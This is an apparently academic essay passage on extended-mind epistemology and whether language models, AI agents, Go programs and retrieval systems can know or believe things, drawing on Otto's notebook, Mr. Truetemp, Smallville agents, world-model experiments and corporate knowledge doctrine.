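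Pedersen and Bjerring use reliabilism to argue from extended belief to extended knowledge, meaning knowledge that depends partly on something outside the person's body. Under reliabilism, a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process sustains it, wherever it is stored. If Otto has beliefs in his notebook and mostly copies from good sources, many of those beliefs are true and his way of keeping them is reliable. So he knows the true ones before he looks them up.

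The process has two parts, however, and a notebook contributes only to the second. Carter and Kallestrup (2018), in *Extended circularity*, call the notebook conditionally reliable, because it mostly returns truths if Otto has recorded truths. If 90 percent of what he writes down is true and he later reads 99 percent of his entries correctly, about 89 percent of what he retrieves will be true and correctly read. If he filled it with rumors that were right half the time, careful handwriting wouldn't make them more accurate. Databases similarly preserve entries almost perfectly but depend on someone else to make sure the entries are accurate.

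Whether a process is reliable also depends on how we describe it. Otto's lucky address counts as knowledge if we describe its source as an official leaflet, since those are generally reliable, but not if we describe it as a leaflet from a printer who invents street numbers. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, and it is just as difficult for language models. Suppose a model gives the right address for 95 percent of famous museums, 40 percent of small galleries and 70 percent of all the places on some list. Its answer about the Museum of Modern Art comes from a very reliable process or a mediocre one, depending on which figure we use. To choose a figure without simply picking the answer we prefer, we would have to find out whether the model retrieves the addresses of famous museums and small galleries in the same way.

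### Whose success is it?

In a thought experiment by the philosopher Keith Lehrer, a surgeon secretly implants a tiny thermometer in the head of a man called Mr. Truetemp. The device gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, which he accepts without wondering where they come from. The process is extremely reliable, but most epistemologists deny that he knows the temperature. According to Carter and Kallestrup, a natural explanation is that the credit for his being right belongs to the implant. This supports what they call an ability condition: a person knows something only if significant credit for their being right belongs to their own cognitive ability.

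The condition also explains the leaflet case, in which the printer's lucky guess accounts for Otto's success better than anything Otto did. It doesn't explain every case of luck, because Barney uses good eyesight when he happens to look at the one real barn among nine facades. Duncan Pritchard, who has done most to connect the ability condition with the extended mind, therefore combines it with a separate condition against luck. For the ability condition, his chapter of *Extended Epistemology* requires only abilities such as good eyesight, not more demanding intellectual virtues such as honesty or open-mindedness.

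The ability condition does not require abilities to be inside the head. Pritchard thinks a notebook could be part of Otto's ability if Otto has properly integrated it into the way he thinks. But he adds that if someone fitted Otto with a reliable information device, and Otto used it with no idea where its information came from or whether it was reliable, the true beliefs he got from it would not be knowledge. Otto has to recognize that his notebook is a good source as well as rely on it.

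Carter and Kallestrup turn this into a further condition, that the person endorse the resource as reliable, and they argue that the endorsement must itself have a sound basis. If Mr. Truetemp came to trust his temperature beliefs because of a message in a fortune cookie, he would know no more than before. They then ask how Otto could establish that his notebook is reliable without relying on his failing memory or on the notebook itself. They consider whether other people could help. A friend might check Otto's entries against the city and find them accurate, but Otto would then have to remember her verdict or write it down, which seems to bring the puzzle back.

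The condition may be too strong. Inga has probably never considered whether her memory is reliable, and small children know many things without being able to ask the question. Carter and Kallestrup suggest that the condition might not apply when a resource replaces something people are normally born with. That would exempt Otto, whose notebook replaces his memory, but not Mr. Truetemp.

Another difference is that Otto can find out when his notebook is wrong. If he walks to the address and finds a car park, he can cross out the entry, whereas Mr. Truetemp never checks his beliefs against a thermometer. So Otto can meet the weaker requirement of giving up a source that proves unreliable, and Mr. Truetemp probably can't. Clark's *What "extended me" knows* (2015) discusses a related tension. The more smoothly a tool works, the less its user thinks about it, yet using it skilfully seems to require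 watching for mistakes. Clark's solution relies on the brain monitoring for mistakes without conscious attention.

Mr. Truetemp's implanted thermometer is a good comparison for a fact that researchers have edited into a language model's parameters, but a poor one for what the model learned in pre-training. The surgeon added the device to a man who already had eyes, skin and a memory. Any abilities a newly trained model has come from its parameters, so there were no earlier abilities for the parameters to add to.

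### What Calvisius Sabinus got right

The Roman philosopher Seneca described a very rich man, Calvisius Sabinus, whose memory was so bad that he sometimes forgot the names of Ulysses, Achilles and Priam. He bought expensive slaves and had each memorize epic or lyric poetry. At dinner parties they stood at the foot of his couch, and he asked them for lines to repeat to his guests, though he often broke off before the end. Sabinus believed that he knew whatever any of his slaves knew.

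In *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right*, Wheeler thinks Sabinus was right that knowledge depends on ownership, but wrong that the relevant kind is legal ownership. On Wheeler's view, knowing something means deserving credit for believing the truth, and people earn that credit by correctly using mental resources that are their own. Owning a mental resource is nothing more than having it functionally integrated with the rest of one's thinking.

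Sabinus plainly lacks this. It is the slaves who know the poetry. Like Lotte with her electronic history of Europe, he wouldn't notice a guest's misquotation unless he thought to ask.

Wheeler applies the same idea to experiments that Betsy Sparrow and colleagues published in 2011. Participants typed forty pieces of trivia into a computer. Half expected the computer to save the statements, and half expected it to erase them. Those who expected the statements to be erased remembered more of them, while telling people to remember made no significant difference. In a further experiment, people who didn't remember a statement tended to remember where the computer had stored it. According to Wheeler, if the computer is part of their minds, such people know the fact before they look it up, but if it is an aid outside their minds, they know only where to find it. The experiments show how people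 divide the work between brain and computer, but not whether the computer is part of the mind.

On this view, we have to decide whether a person's mind is extended before we can decide whether their knowledge is, and some cases suggest that long use alone can't settle the first question. Ken Aizawa imagines Otis, a chemistry student who skips his classes, smuggles note cards into the exam and gets an A. When his tutor finds out, she fails him because he hasn't used the abilities that the exam was meant to test. Wheeler replies that Otis hadn't yet made the cards part of his ordinary thinking, and that if he had used them for long enough, he might have grounds to appeal. That seems too generous if Otis only copies. He couldn't answer a question about a reaction that isn't on any card, however many years he had carried them. For the information on the cards to count as his own, he must also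 be able to combine it with other things he knows.

Krist Vaesen argues against the credit condition itself with the case of Sissi, an airport inspector whose scanner occasionally displays a fake weapon to keep her alert. She spots a real gun that she would probably have missed without this feature. Vaesen thinks that she knows the gun is there but that the credit belongs to the scanner or to whoever installed it. Wheeler replies that if the scanner is part of Sissi's cognitive system, the credit is hers, and that if it isn't, the case is irrelevant to extended minds. He concedes that knowledge may not always require credit. A simpler reply is that Sissi deserves the credit because she recognized the gun, just as she would if coffee had kept her alert.

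### Extending skills but not facts

In *A Partial Defense of Extended Knowledge*, Brogaard (2014) accepts that knowledge can extend beyond the body but denies that Otto's case is an example. On the way to the museum, Otto has to stop and look at his notebook, perhaps several times, while Inga doesn't. The best explanation of this difference is that only Inga remembers the address. Otto learns it afresh each time he looks, so his notebook causes new beliefs rather than containing a standing one. Someone who looks up the museum's address on a phone is in the same position.

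Chalmers had already conceded something similar when he asked why Otto opens his notebook. The notebook entry still explains why Otto keeps ending up on the same street, though. Brogaard's argument also relies on the premise that standing beliefs are in long-term memory. Defenders of the extended mind would accept that premise only if a notebook could be part of long-term memory.

Brogaard holds that the real examples of extended knowledge are skills. Miguel Nicolelis and colleagues recorded the brain activity of monkeys walking on a treadmill at Duke University and used the signals to make a robot in Japan walk. The monkeys watched the robot's legs on a screen. When the researchers stopped the treadmill, the monkeys kept the robot walking with their brain activity alone, as long as they received rewards. Their neurons had changed their firing patterns to incorporate the robot's legs. Brogaard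 concludes that the robot's capacities partly constituted the monkeys' knowledge of how to move it.

One could object that a pianist's skill doesn't include the piano, even though she needs one to show it. Brogaard would presumably reply that practice had made the robot part of the monkeys' control of movement, but years of practice also change a pianist's brain. The distinction between skills and facts is useful either way. An astronomer's skill with a telescope might extend to the telescope even if the facts she learns with it are stored in her head.

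In later work that Pedersen and Bjerring describe, Carter and Kallestrup treat integration as a matter of degree instead of looking for a fixed list of conditions. The more conditions a resource meets, the more integrated it is, and knowledge takes more integration than belief. They can therefore say that Mr. Truetemp's implant gives him beliefs but not knowledge, since he doesn't know the implant exists.

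Pedersen and Bjerring doubt that the stricter conditions keep extended knowledge within modest limits, because a brain implant could also meet them. In their example, a woman understands her implant and has good reason to trust it. When she learns that Jimi Hendrix was born on November 27, not September 18, the implant corrects the date and changes his star sign from Virgo to Sagittarius.

### Knowing as a capacity

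These accounts all define knowledge as belief plus something else. Another approach treats knowing as a capacity. For Robert Stalnaker, to know something is to possess the information and have the capacity to use it in action. Possessing information already requires truth and reliability, because a state carries information only if it depends on the facts.

This account helps with Albert, who gives the year of Queen Elizabeth's death correctly but thinks he is guessing. He can use the information to answer a quiz question, though he might not bet money on it, so he knows it for some purposes without feeling confident. The account also explains why McCarthy's thermostat stops knowing anything when someone cuts its wires to the furnace. But a working thermostat uses temperature information in its one kind of action, so it counts as a knower unless the account also requires a range of uses.

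Stephen Hetherington argues that knowing *that* something is so is a kind of knowing *how* to do something. Philosophers usually distinguish the two. Brogaard gives the example of Tim, who studies two books about skiing and discovers on the slope that he still can't ski. Intellectualists nevertheless try to explain knowing how as a kind of knowing that, which is the reverse of Hetherington's view. For Hetherington, knowing that the museum is on 53rd Street is know-how that people show when they answer questions about the museum, give directions to it or correct a mistake in a guidebook. People can therefore know the same fact better or worse. Otto may know the address well enough to get there but less well than Inga, who would also notice if a taxi was going the wrong way.

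In *Knowing That as Knowing How*, Piccinini and Hetherington connect this view with neuroscience. They divide knowledge of a fact into four abilities: representing the fact, grounding the representation in the fact, using it to guide action when needed, and storing traces of it.

On this account, a system's inner states must meet several conditions to count as representations. Relations among the states must match relations among the things they stand for, as distances on a map match distances in a city. The states must also carry information about those things, which here means only that a state's occurrence makes the fact it indicates more probable, whereas Dretske required certainty. Signals from the things must be able to activate the states, and some of the states must also be able to occur when the things are absent, as in memory. The system must be able to use the states to guide its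 actions because they have these features. Finally, their content must be original rather than derived.

The entry in Otto's notebook fails this last requirement, although a state of Otto and the notebook together might meet it. A directory fails almost all of the requirements. A trained language model has a better claim to knowledge, but signals from the museum reach it only through text and pictures that people have made. Whether such indirect contact can ground a representation in the fact is debatable. Piccinini and Hetherington limit their account to the basic knowledge of the world that most animals have.

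Tacit knowledge, a more modest capacity, may be enough for some purposes. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. Roughly, a system tacitly knows something if one internal state is the common cause of all the performances that reflect that knowledge. By this standard, a model tacitly knows the museum's address if the same state causes its directions, its walking times and its corrections, while Block's table of conversations has no tacit knowledge. Davies had doubted that neural networks could meet his definition. The definition is attractive because researchers can test whether a model meets it by changing the state and seeing which answers change, but a model can meet it without having beliefs or deserving any credit.

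### Instrumental knowledge and world models

The philosopher L. A. Paul has developed a capacity account specifically for language models. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, grant them "instrumental knowledge", which consists in having certain abilities. The account has three parts:

- The model must produce appropriate outputs across some range of tasks, such as summarizing or arithmetic.
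- Its success is evidence that it has worked out the structure of those tasks, as opposed to having memorized the answers.
- People also have "worldly" knowledge, which rests on world models. A world model represents things and how they affect one another, so that a thinker can work out what would happen if something changed. A model's instrumental knowledge approaches worldly knowledge to the extent that the task structure it has learned includes a world model.

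Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, reject even the first kind of knowledge. "The map does not know the way home", they write, and a language model, too, is a tool that people use for their own purposes. They also argue that prediction, however good, can't produce an understanding of causes. Someone who repeatedly sees green, yellow and red light on a wall can predict the next color without knowing that there is a traffic light outside or what would change the sequence. People learn about causes by acting and seeing what difference it makes.

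The first argument would also deny knowledge to guide dogs, which people use for their own purposes but which may well know the way home. The argument about causes is better, and experiments bear on it. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the state of each square from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity as if a piece had changed color, the model's predictions of legal moves changed to fit the altered board. This second result matters more than the readout because it shows that the model was using its representation of the board to choose moves.

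Prediction doesn't always produce such a picture. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models nearly always gave routes that a driver could follow, but the street map implied by their choices contained streets that don't exist. Closing 1 percent of the streets reduced one model's accuracy from nearly 100 percent to 67 percent. Models trained on random routes had more accurate maps than those trained on efficient ones, probably because their training data included more of the possible turns. In 2025 the same group trained a model that predicted the orbits of planets very well, but when they adapted it to calculate the forces involved, its results didn't follow Newton's law of gravity.

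These were small models that each learned from one kind of sequence, so they provide little evidence about how much of the world the largest language models represent. They do show that learning to predict well sometimes produces a working world model and sometimes doesn't. Whether a language model has a world model of a particular subject therefore has to be tested. For the museum, one could tell a model that 53rd Street is closed and ask for a way in from 54th.

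The traffic-light argument also fits some kinds of training better than others. Unlike the lights on the wall, text contains many reports of what happened when people intervened in something. Developers now train models to write programs by letting them run the code and rewarding the versions that work. When a model changes a line and a test then fails, it receives evidence of what its own output caused. Goddu and colleagues would answer that the model still has no aims of its own. That is an objection to calling it an agent, but it doesn't show that the model has learned nothing about causes.

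### Five definitions and a survey

Because there are many accounts of knowledge, researchers who say that a model "knows" something may mean different things. Many count a model as knowing a fact if it correctly completes one sentence about that fact. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar et al., 2024) translates five definitions from epistemology into conditions for language models. It compares them using a small version of Meta's Llama 3 and one fact, that platypuses are mammals.

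| Definition | What the model must do | Result for Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent true belief | Be confident of a true claim and of everything that follows from it, and believe nothing that implies the claim is false | Does not know |
| Justified true belief | Be confident of a true claim that good reasoning or a clear source supports | Knows |
| Knowledge as basic | Have the claim in a store of known things | No useful test |
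| Intellectual virtue | Believe a true claim only because it aims at the truth | Not tested |
| Successful prediction | Believe a true claim and probably be right about its relevant consequences | Knows |

The model's answers were that platypuses are mammals, that they have fur, that they lay eggs, and that mammals don't lay eggs. The last two together imply that platypuses aren't mammals, so the model failed the first test. It passed the second with a step-by-step explanation of which features of mammals platypuses have. It passed the last because the belief that mammals don't lay eggs is true of nearly all mammals.

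The failure is more a reason to doubt the first definition than to doubt the model. Many people who know that platypuses are mammals would also say that mammals don't lay eggs, just as they say that birds fly while knowing that penguins don't. If knowing a claim requires believing everything that follows from it, the problem of logical omniscience returns, and people know almost nothing. The second test, by contrast, is too easy to pass, because a good explanation that a model produces on request may have played no part in its original answer.

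Fierro and colleagues also surveyed 105 people, about half of whom considered themselves philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. When asked whether language models know things now, 54 percent of the philosophers said no and 11 percent said yes. Among the computer scientists, 31 percent said no and 34 percent said yes. The share answering yes rose to 24 percent of the philosophers and 55 percent of the computer scientists when they were asked whether such models could know things in theory.

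The paper appeared in October 2024, so these are opinions about models that are now more than two years old. The groups were also small. There were about 38 computer scientists, so the 31 percent who said no were about a dozen people, and one changed answer would have moved the figure by almost three points.

Some of the disagreement is about what knowledge is. About half the computer scientists agreed that true belief is enough, and about half the philosophers disagreed. In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) likewise trace disputes about these systems to deeper disagreements about language and cognition. Some of the answers may also reflect how Fierro and colleagues worded the definitions. 84 percent of the philosophers rejected the view of knowledge as basic. But Timothy Williamson, who developed that view, holds that knowledge can't be broken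 down into belief plus other ingredients. His view doesn't require a separate store of known things.

The definition based on intellectual virtue was the most popular among philosophers, with 62 percent in favor, and tied for first among computer scientists at 57 percent. It is also the hardest to apply to a model. Fierro and colleagues suggest checking whether the model's internal activity distinguishes reliable training text from unreliable text, and whether its answer can be traced to the reliable text.

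## Who or what is the knower in an artificial system?

Even if a model's answer about the museum comes from reliable text, it is unclear what would know the address. In Otto's case, the knower is Otto, not his notebook. The four notebook conditions presuppose someone who consults the notebook, trusts it and walks to 53rd Street. In a machine, the knower could be the abstract algorithm, the procedure that trained the model, the parameters, the running model, or a larger system with memory files and tools.

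### From the algorithm to the running system

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a woman called Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because an AI system called SmartCredit has given her a credit score of 550. SmartCredit is a network with ten layers of 128 simple units and about 150,000 weighted connections. Before training, it had nothing to do with credit. Programmers fed it millions of old cases, compared its scores with those of human assessors, and had it adjust its weights to reduce the difference. With other training data, the same network could have learned to guess people's politics or favorite movies.

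So the information about creditworthiness is in the weights, not in the bare pattern of units and connections. But the weights, like a directory, can't do anything on their own. A printout of all 150,000 couldn't score anyone. Cappelen and Dever also distinguish an AI system's abstract mathematical structure from the chips and wires that implement it. Like the halving procedure for directories, the structure can't act on anything, so the candidate knower has to be a running implementation.

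Lucie also asks what the bank can learn about her from the number 13,483, the output of one unit in the middle of the network. The bank replies that the number means nothing by itself, and that the bank can learn something only from the network as a whole. Clark similarly denied that a single neuron is a cognitive system. If a running network knows anything, it knows it partly by means of its weights, just as Inga remembers partly by means of the connections between her neurons.

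### What does a Go program know?

The training procedure is easy to confuse with the model it produces. Suppose a program like DeepMind's AlphaZero makes neural networks play Go against each other, works out which one won, and uses the results to improve them. After enough games, the networks play better than any person.

The trained network is a more natural candidate for knowing how to play Go than the procedure that trained it. The network applies what it has learned to positions that have never occurred before, and it may know about Go in roughly the way a dog knows about running. The training procedure needs no strategy of its own, just as evolution produced animals that avoid danger without knowing what danger is.

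A Go program's training procedure contains the rules of Go and the condition for winning, since otherwise it couldn't determine who had won. The rules are easy to read from its code. If a system knows something when it has an accurate model from which that information is easy to extract, the procedure seems to know the rules. One reply is that the code is too simple to count as a mental model. Saying that quicksort, a standard sorting algorithm, "knows how" to sort lists adds nothing to saying that it sorts them except a misleading suggestion of a mind.

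The narrow use of the rules is a better reason for excluding them than their simplicity, because the museum's address is simple too. The training program applies the rules to run and score games, but it can't use them to teach a beginner or work out how a smaller board would change the opening. The trained network can only evaluate positions and propose moves, but it uses what it has learned in a vast range of positions.

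A program could consist of the instruction to train a network for a million years and then play Go. It would know less about Go than a beginner when it starts, and more than any champion when it finishes training. Both claims can be true if knowledge belongs to a system at a particular time. The instruction makes good moves obtainable, as the number N makes its prime factors obtainable, but a million years is too long for almost any purpose.

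The finished player may also be more than a network. During a game, AlphaZero looks ahead by trying out continuations according to the rules. If the network rates a move poorly and the search then shows that it wins, the two together have found out something the network alone didn't know.

### Encyclopedias and libraries

The same distinction between a part and a larger system matters for chatbots. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), by the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, allows that a language model "encodes", "stores" or "contains" knowledge, but in the sense that an encyclopedia does. At a basic level, the model only predicts which words are likely to follow which others.

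In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explains that the claim was about a language model in the strict sense, the bare function that returns probabilities for the next token. Some readers had taken it for a dismissal of chatbots in general. People confusingly use the same name for the larger systems built around that function. Shanahan thinks belief is conceptually tied to behavior, so a larger system that does things comes closer to what people ordinarily call a believer.

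Giving "53rd" a high probability as the next word isn't the same as asserting that the museum is on 53rd Street. If the preceding text is a novel in which the museum has moved to Brooklyn, the same function will give "Brooklyn" a high probability. Nothing in the function's definition distinguishes outputs that express a belief from outputs that continue a fiction.

However, knowing that a model's task is "sequence prediction" tells us little about how the model performs it. Shanahan accepts that, in learning to predict, models may have developed mechanisms that deserve words like "knowledge" and "belief". The Othello network that tracked the state of the board is a small example. The encyclopedia comparison also leaves out retrieval. A reader has to find the right page of an encyclopedia and understand it, whereas a running model can be asked for the address and will find it without the reader's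 help. The comparison therefore fits stored weights better than a running model.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which she calls cultural technologies. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, names this view "bibliotechnism" and begins by defending it. An obvious difficulty is that models write meaningful sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald answer with the example of an n-gram model, a much simpler program that chooses each word according to how often it followed the previous few words in a collection of text. Such a program can produce a new sentence, but the sentence still gets its meaning from the people who wrote the collection.

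New names are harder to explain on the library view. Suppose a user describes a stray cat and asks a model what to call it. The model suggests "Admiral" and then uses the name in a story about the cat. Nobody used "Admiral" for this cat in the training text, so the name can't have inherited its reference from there. A defender of the library view could say that the user fixed the reference by accepting the name. That reply is less convincing when an AI agent invents a label for a software bug in working notes that no person reads.

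Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the library view can handle such cases only by becoming so complicated that it loses much of its appeal. Crediting the model with beliefs, desires and intentions gives a simpler explanation and better predictions. But they offer this as evidence only to people with some confidence in interpretationism, the view, close to Dennett's, that to have beliefs is to be interpretable as having them. Someone who thinks Block's table of conversations refutes interpretationism can accept everything they report about names and still doubt that the model believes anything.

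### Agents with written memories

Many commercial products combine a fine-tuned model with tools such as a search engine, as Trott points out in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some of these larger systems, which they call language agents, have beliefs. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023.

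Each resident of Smallville begins with a backstory in plain English. A program records the resident's observations as sentences in a file called the memory stream. Because the file becomes long, the program has a language model score the memories for importance and select those relevant to the present situation. The model draws general conclusions from these memories and plans the resident's day, and the program adds the plan to the file. One resident's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. That resident went around town inviting the others, asked what they would like to do, and worked their answers into its plans.

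Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think that such an agent believes something when its memory stream contains a sentence stating it, and desires something when the stream contains a sentence of the form "You desire that...". They compare the language model to only one part of the agent, its cerebral cortex. The surrounding program gives each sentence its role by determining how the sentence affects what the agent does.

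The memory stream closely resembles Otto's notebook. It even comes close to meeting the past-endorsement criterion, because each sentence enters the stream through the agent's own observation or reflection, whereas pre-training set the parameters without any such step.

Smallville also provides a reason to count the agent, and not the model, as the knower. Every resident runs on the same model, so if the model were the knower, everyone in town would know about the party as soon as one of them began to plan it. But the others learn of it only through an invitation. The residents do all have the information in the model's parameters, such as the date of Valentine's Day. A single system can therefore hold some information of its own and some that every other system running the same model also holds.

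But a sentence in the file isn't always a belief. Suppose an agent writes down that the party starts at five and later hears that it starts at six. If nothing removes the old entry, the file contains both, like the two pages of Otto's notebook on the museum's address and its demolition. The agent may arrive at five because the program happened to select the older memory. It seems better to say that the agent believes what its memory selection and planning would lead it to act on. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could accept this, since they already appeal to dispositions to explain why the sentences count as beliefs.

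### ChatGPT as a believer

More recently, Cappelen and Dever have ascribed beliefs to ChatGPT itself. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) quotes their "Whole Hog Thesis", according to which ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" on par with humans, able to know, believe, desire and wonder about things.

They argue that observers make sense of chatbots by ascribing many attitudes to them together. If a chatbot corrects a user's arithmetic and then apologizes for being blunt, one might say that it knew the right answer, wanted to help and realized it had been rude. Each ascription helps explain the others, and it would be hard to keep one and drop the rest.

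*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* agrees with Cappelen and Dever that traditional philosophy has human-centered assumptions, but adds that people's judgments about chatbots reflect such assumptions too. If people would describe almost any fluent machine in human terms, how naturally the description comes is weak evidence that it is true. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask separately whether language models have internal representations and whether they have dispositions to act. They argue that the models do well on representation by several philosophical accounts, including those based on information, causes and structure.

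The name "ChatGPT" is also ambiguous. OpenAI has sold a series of models under that name, and each holds a huge number of conversations at once. Suppose one user convinces ChatGPT that a museum has moved to 51st Street while another user is getting directions to the museum on 53rd. Either ChatGPT believes the museum is at both addresses, or there are two believers, each of them the model running in one conversation. The second description better predicts the answers each user gets. It implies that a believer may last only as long as its conversation, unless the software saves what the user said.

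### Extended minds without people

The extended mind thesis might seem to support machine minds directly. Pellegrino and Garasic (2020), in *Artificial intelligences as extended minds. Why not?*, ask why a system without biological parts shouldn't produce knowledge if a brain with a pencil and paper can. Clark holds that something can be part of a cognitive system without being cognitive on its own. Pellegrino and Garasic infer that there is no rule about which parts are allowed, so a brain isn't required. They conclude that if minds can extend, a system made up of AIs and their surroundings could have a mind.

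They also answer Adams and Aizawa, who defended the special status of brains by pointing out that phones, DVD players and similar devices process information differently from brains and can't understand language, recognize faces or drive cars. AI systems can do all three, so this evidence no longer favors brains.

The inference about parts is weaker. No part of a car is a car, but a car still needs an engine. Otto might be just as essential to the system he forms with his notebook, since he wants to see the exhibition, reads the entry and decides to go. Showing that a machine could replace him requires showing that it can do these things. That would be an ordinary functionalist argument, and the notebook example would not strengthen it.

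In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) compared Otto with Digital Andy, a system they built. They divided 58 of Clark's publications, almost a million words, into 7,931 paragraphs. For each paragraph, they computed a list of 1,536 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. When someone asks a question, an app computes a list for the question, finds the 20 paragraphs with the closest lists, and passes them to a version of GPT-3.5 along with the question. This method, retrieval-augmented generation, leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

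When asked "Who is Otto?" without the retrieved passages, the model commented on the Germanic origins of the name, but with them it described the man in the thought experiment. It could also answer a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, except when the researchers divided the texts into longer sections, which made the search miss the passage about her.

However, the model could already produce some of this without retrieving anything. It identified Otto correctly when the researchers merely told it to imitate Clark. Smart and colleagues compare this to Inga using a notebook for an address that she also remembers. They argue that her memory doesn't disqualify the notebook as long as she acts on what she reads. Digital Andy seems to use the passages it receives, since some of its answers contained connections that the model failed to make without them.

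Smart and colleagues nevertheless concluded that Digital Andy isn't an extended system. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to go to the museum, but in Digital Andy the app does the searching before the model receives anything. The process starts and ends with the app, so the model could equally be called an extension of the app. They call this the agency problem, though a footnote says that the three disagree about how much it matters. The problem doesn't arise for models that decide when to search, as many AI agents now do.

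The requirement may also be too strict. Inga recalls most things without deciding to. The smell of floor polish may remind her of her old school, and the memory is still hers. If a model can benefit from a search it didn't start, the agency problem may only show that Smart and colleagues drew the boundary too narrowly. The app, database and model together start their own searches, and this larger system is a better candidate for having the information in Clark's books.

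### Must the knower be conscious?

Otto consciously accepted what he wrote in his notebook, and Chalmers thinks a standing belief plausibly has to be available to consciousness. But "conscious" can mean two things, which the philosopher Ned Block called phenomenal and access consciousness. A person is phenomenally conscious if there is something it feels like to be them, while information is access conscious if it is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action.

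The notebook conditions seem to require only that information be available. A system can retrieve an address, accept it without a further check and use it to plan a route, whether or not doing so feels like anything. Availability isn't trivial, though, since the patient who could post a card through a slot but couldn't report the slot's angle had the angle available for posting the card but not for speech or reasoning.

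On Eric Schwitzgebel's account, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss, believing something also includes being disposed to have certain experiences. If Inga found a parking lot where she expected the museum, she would *feel* surprised. A machine that planned and spoke as she does but felt nothing would share only some of her dispositions, so Schwitzgebel's account would count it as a borderline believer.

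Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most theories of belief have no such requirement. They add that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could know that its members had beliefs while remaining unsure whether they were conscious. This is persuasive, although our confidence might depend on an unstated assumption that such sophisticated creatures have experiences. But even if we learned that they had none, it would be odd to deny that they knew where Earth was after they had found their way here.

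Belief could also require experience because of its link to desire. By Robert Stalnaker's definition, people who believe something are inclined to act in ways that would usually get them what they want if the belief were true. Some philosophers define desire in terms of pleasure. If both definitions are right, a machine that can't feel pleasure has no desires and therefore no beliefs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that a person could want to do their duty without taking any pleasure in it. If that is possible, desire depends on what moves someone to act, and a machine could have desires without experience.

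Availability matters more than experience for possessing information. Whether a system can use an address depends on what its other parts can do with it. Experience may still matter to whether we should call the result a belief in the full human sense.

### What a website knows about its visitors

Online shops and social networks use programs to infer what people like from what they click, buy and watch. Some programs recommend what similar customers bought, without representing anyone's preferences as such. Others explicitly estimate psychological traits. In 2015 Wu Youyou and colleagues trained a program on the Facebook "likes" and personality questionnaires of more than 86,000 volunteers. Given about 300 of a person's likes, it could predict many of their traits more accurately than their spouse could.

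Peters (2022), in *Reclaiming Control*, argues that the website's operator reads the user's mind, and that the program is part of the operator's thinking. Peters doesn't think the program reads the user's mind on its own, since that would take some grasp of what a mental state is, including that people can have false beliefs.

According to Peters, it would be strange for an operator to say, "The system recommends this product to her, but that doesn't mean she's likely to want it." The operator uses the system because it identifies what people want. Operators also keep measuring its results and adjusting it, and each adjustment affects the next results. Peters borrows Orestis Palermos's idea that continuous two-way interaction can turn two things into one system. When an astronomer searching for a planet adjusts a telescope, the image changes, and the new image guides the next adjustment.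 Neither the astronomer nor the telescope could find the planet alone.

But two parties can interact continuously without sharing a mind, as tennis players do. The operator also interacts with the program in general, and its staff may look at total sales every morning without ever opening a particular woman's profile. They believe that the system is usually right about customers, much as Laura believes that Wikipedia is usually right about birth dates, but it doesn't follow that they believe this woman wants a tent. The case that a salesperson and the program together know she wants one is much stronger if the salesperson routinely consults her profile before calling her and acts on what it contains.

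Peters makes a similar argument about users. Someone who opens a streaming site without knowing what she wants may reject several suggestions, get new ones, and finally choose a western. In a restaurant, she might find out what she wants by imagining the dishes on the menu and noticing how she responds. Peters concludes that on the streaming site, the user reads her own mind partly through the program.

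That may be true of her wish to see the western, but not of everything the site has inferred. If the program has also classified her as anxious, it can use this to choose advertisements, and an employee with the right password can look it up, but she can't retrieve it. By the standard of access, the program and perhaps the operator have information about her mind that she can't get from them.

Peters adds that treating such programs as parts of users' minds would help protect people. Secretly altering one might then count as personal assault, and inspecting it as an intrusion on private thought. These are reasons to want legal protection, but they aren't evidence about where anyone's mind ends. The proposal also has the awkward result that the same program could be part of both the user's mind and the operator's, just as one notebook would be part of both Otto's mind and his brother Ingo's.

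### What a company knows

Courts have long had to decide what organizations know, because many offenses require knowledge and a company has no brain. Perrier describes two traditional solutions. Under the identification doctrine, a company knows what the people who direct it know. Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a court can combine what different employees know. In 1987 an American appeals court upheld the conviction of the Bank of New England for failing to report large cash withdrawals. The trial judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the total of what its employees knew.

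The collective doctrine prevents companies from avoiding liability by dividing work so finely that nobody knows all the relevant facts. It is less convincing as an account of knowledge, because if one clerk knows about a withdrawal and another knows the reporting rule, but they never speak, nobody can act on both facts.

Both doctrines locate the knowledge in people. In *The Extended Corporate Mind*, the law professor Mihailis Diamantis warns that companies could therefore escape liability as algorithms take over decisions such as who gets a loan. Diamantis applies the extended mind thesis to companies, whose minds would then include their algorithms, as a person's mind might include a calculator or a card index.

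In the version that Peters quotes, a company knows information in its algorithms if two conditions hold. First, the information meets all the notebook conditions except past endorsement, with an employee or algorithm that acts for the company taking Otto's place. Second, using the information benefits the company. The second condition is new, and Diamantis's *Algorithms Acting Badly* helps to explain it. The law already holds companies responsible for employees because companies control them and benefit from their work, and the same reasons apply to algorithms. Control and benefit are a sensible basis for deciding who should pay for harm, but benefit has little to do with knowledge, since a company can know a fact and still lose money by acting on it.

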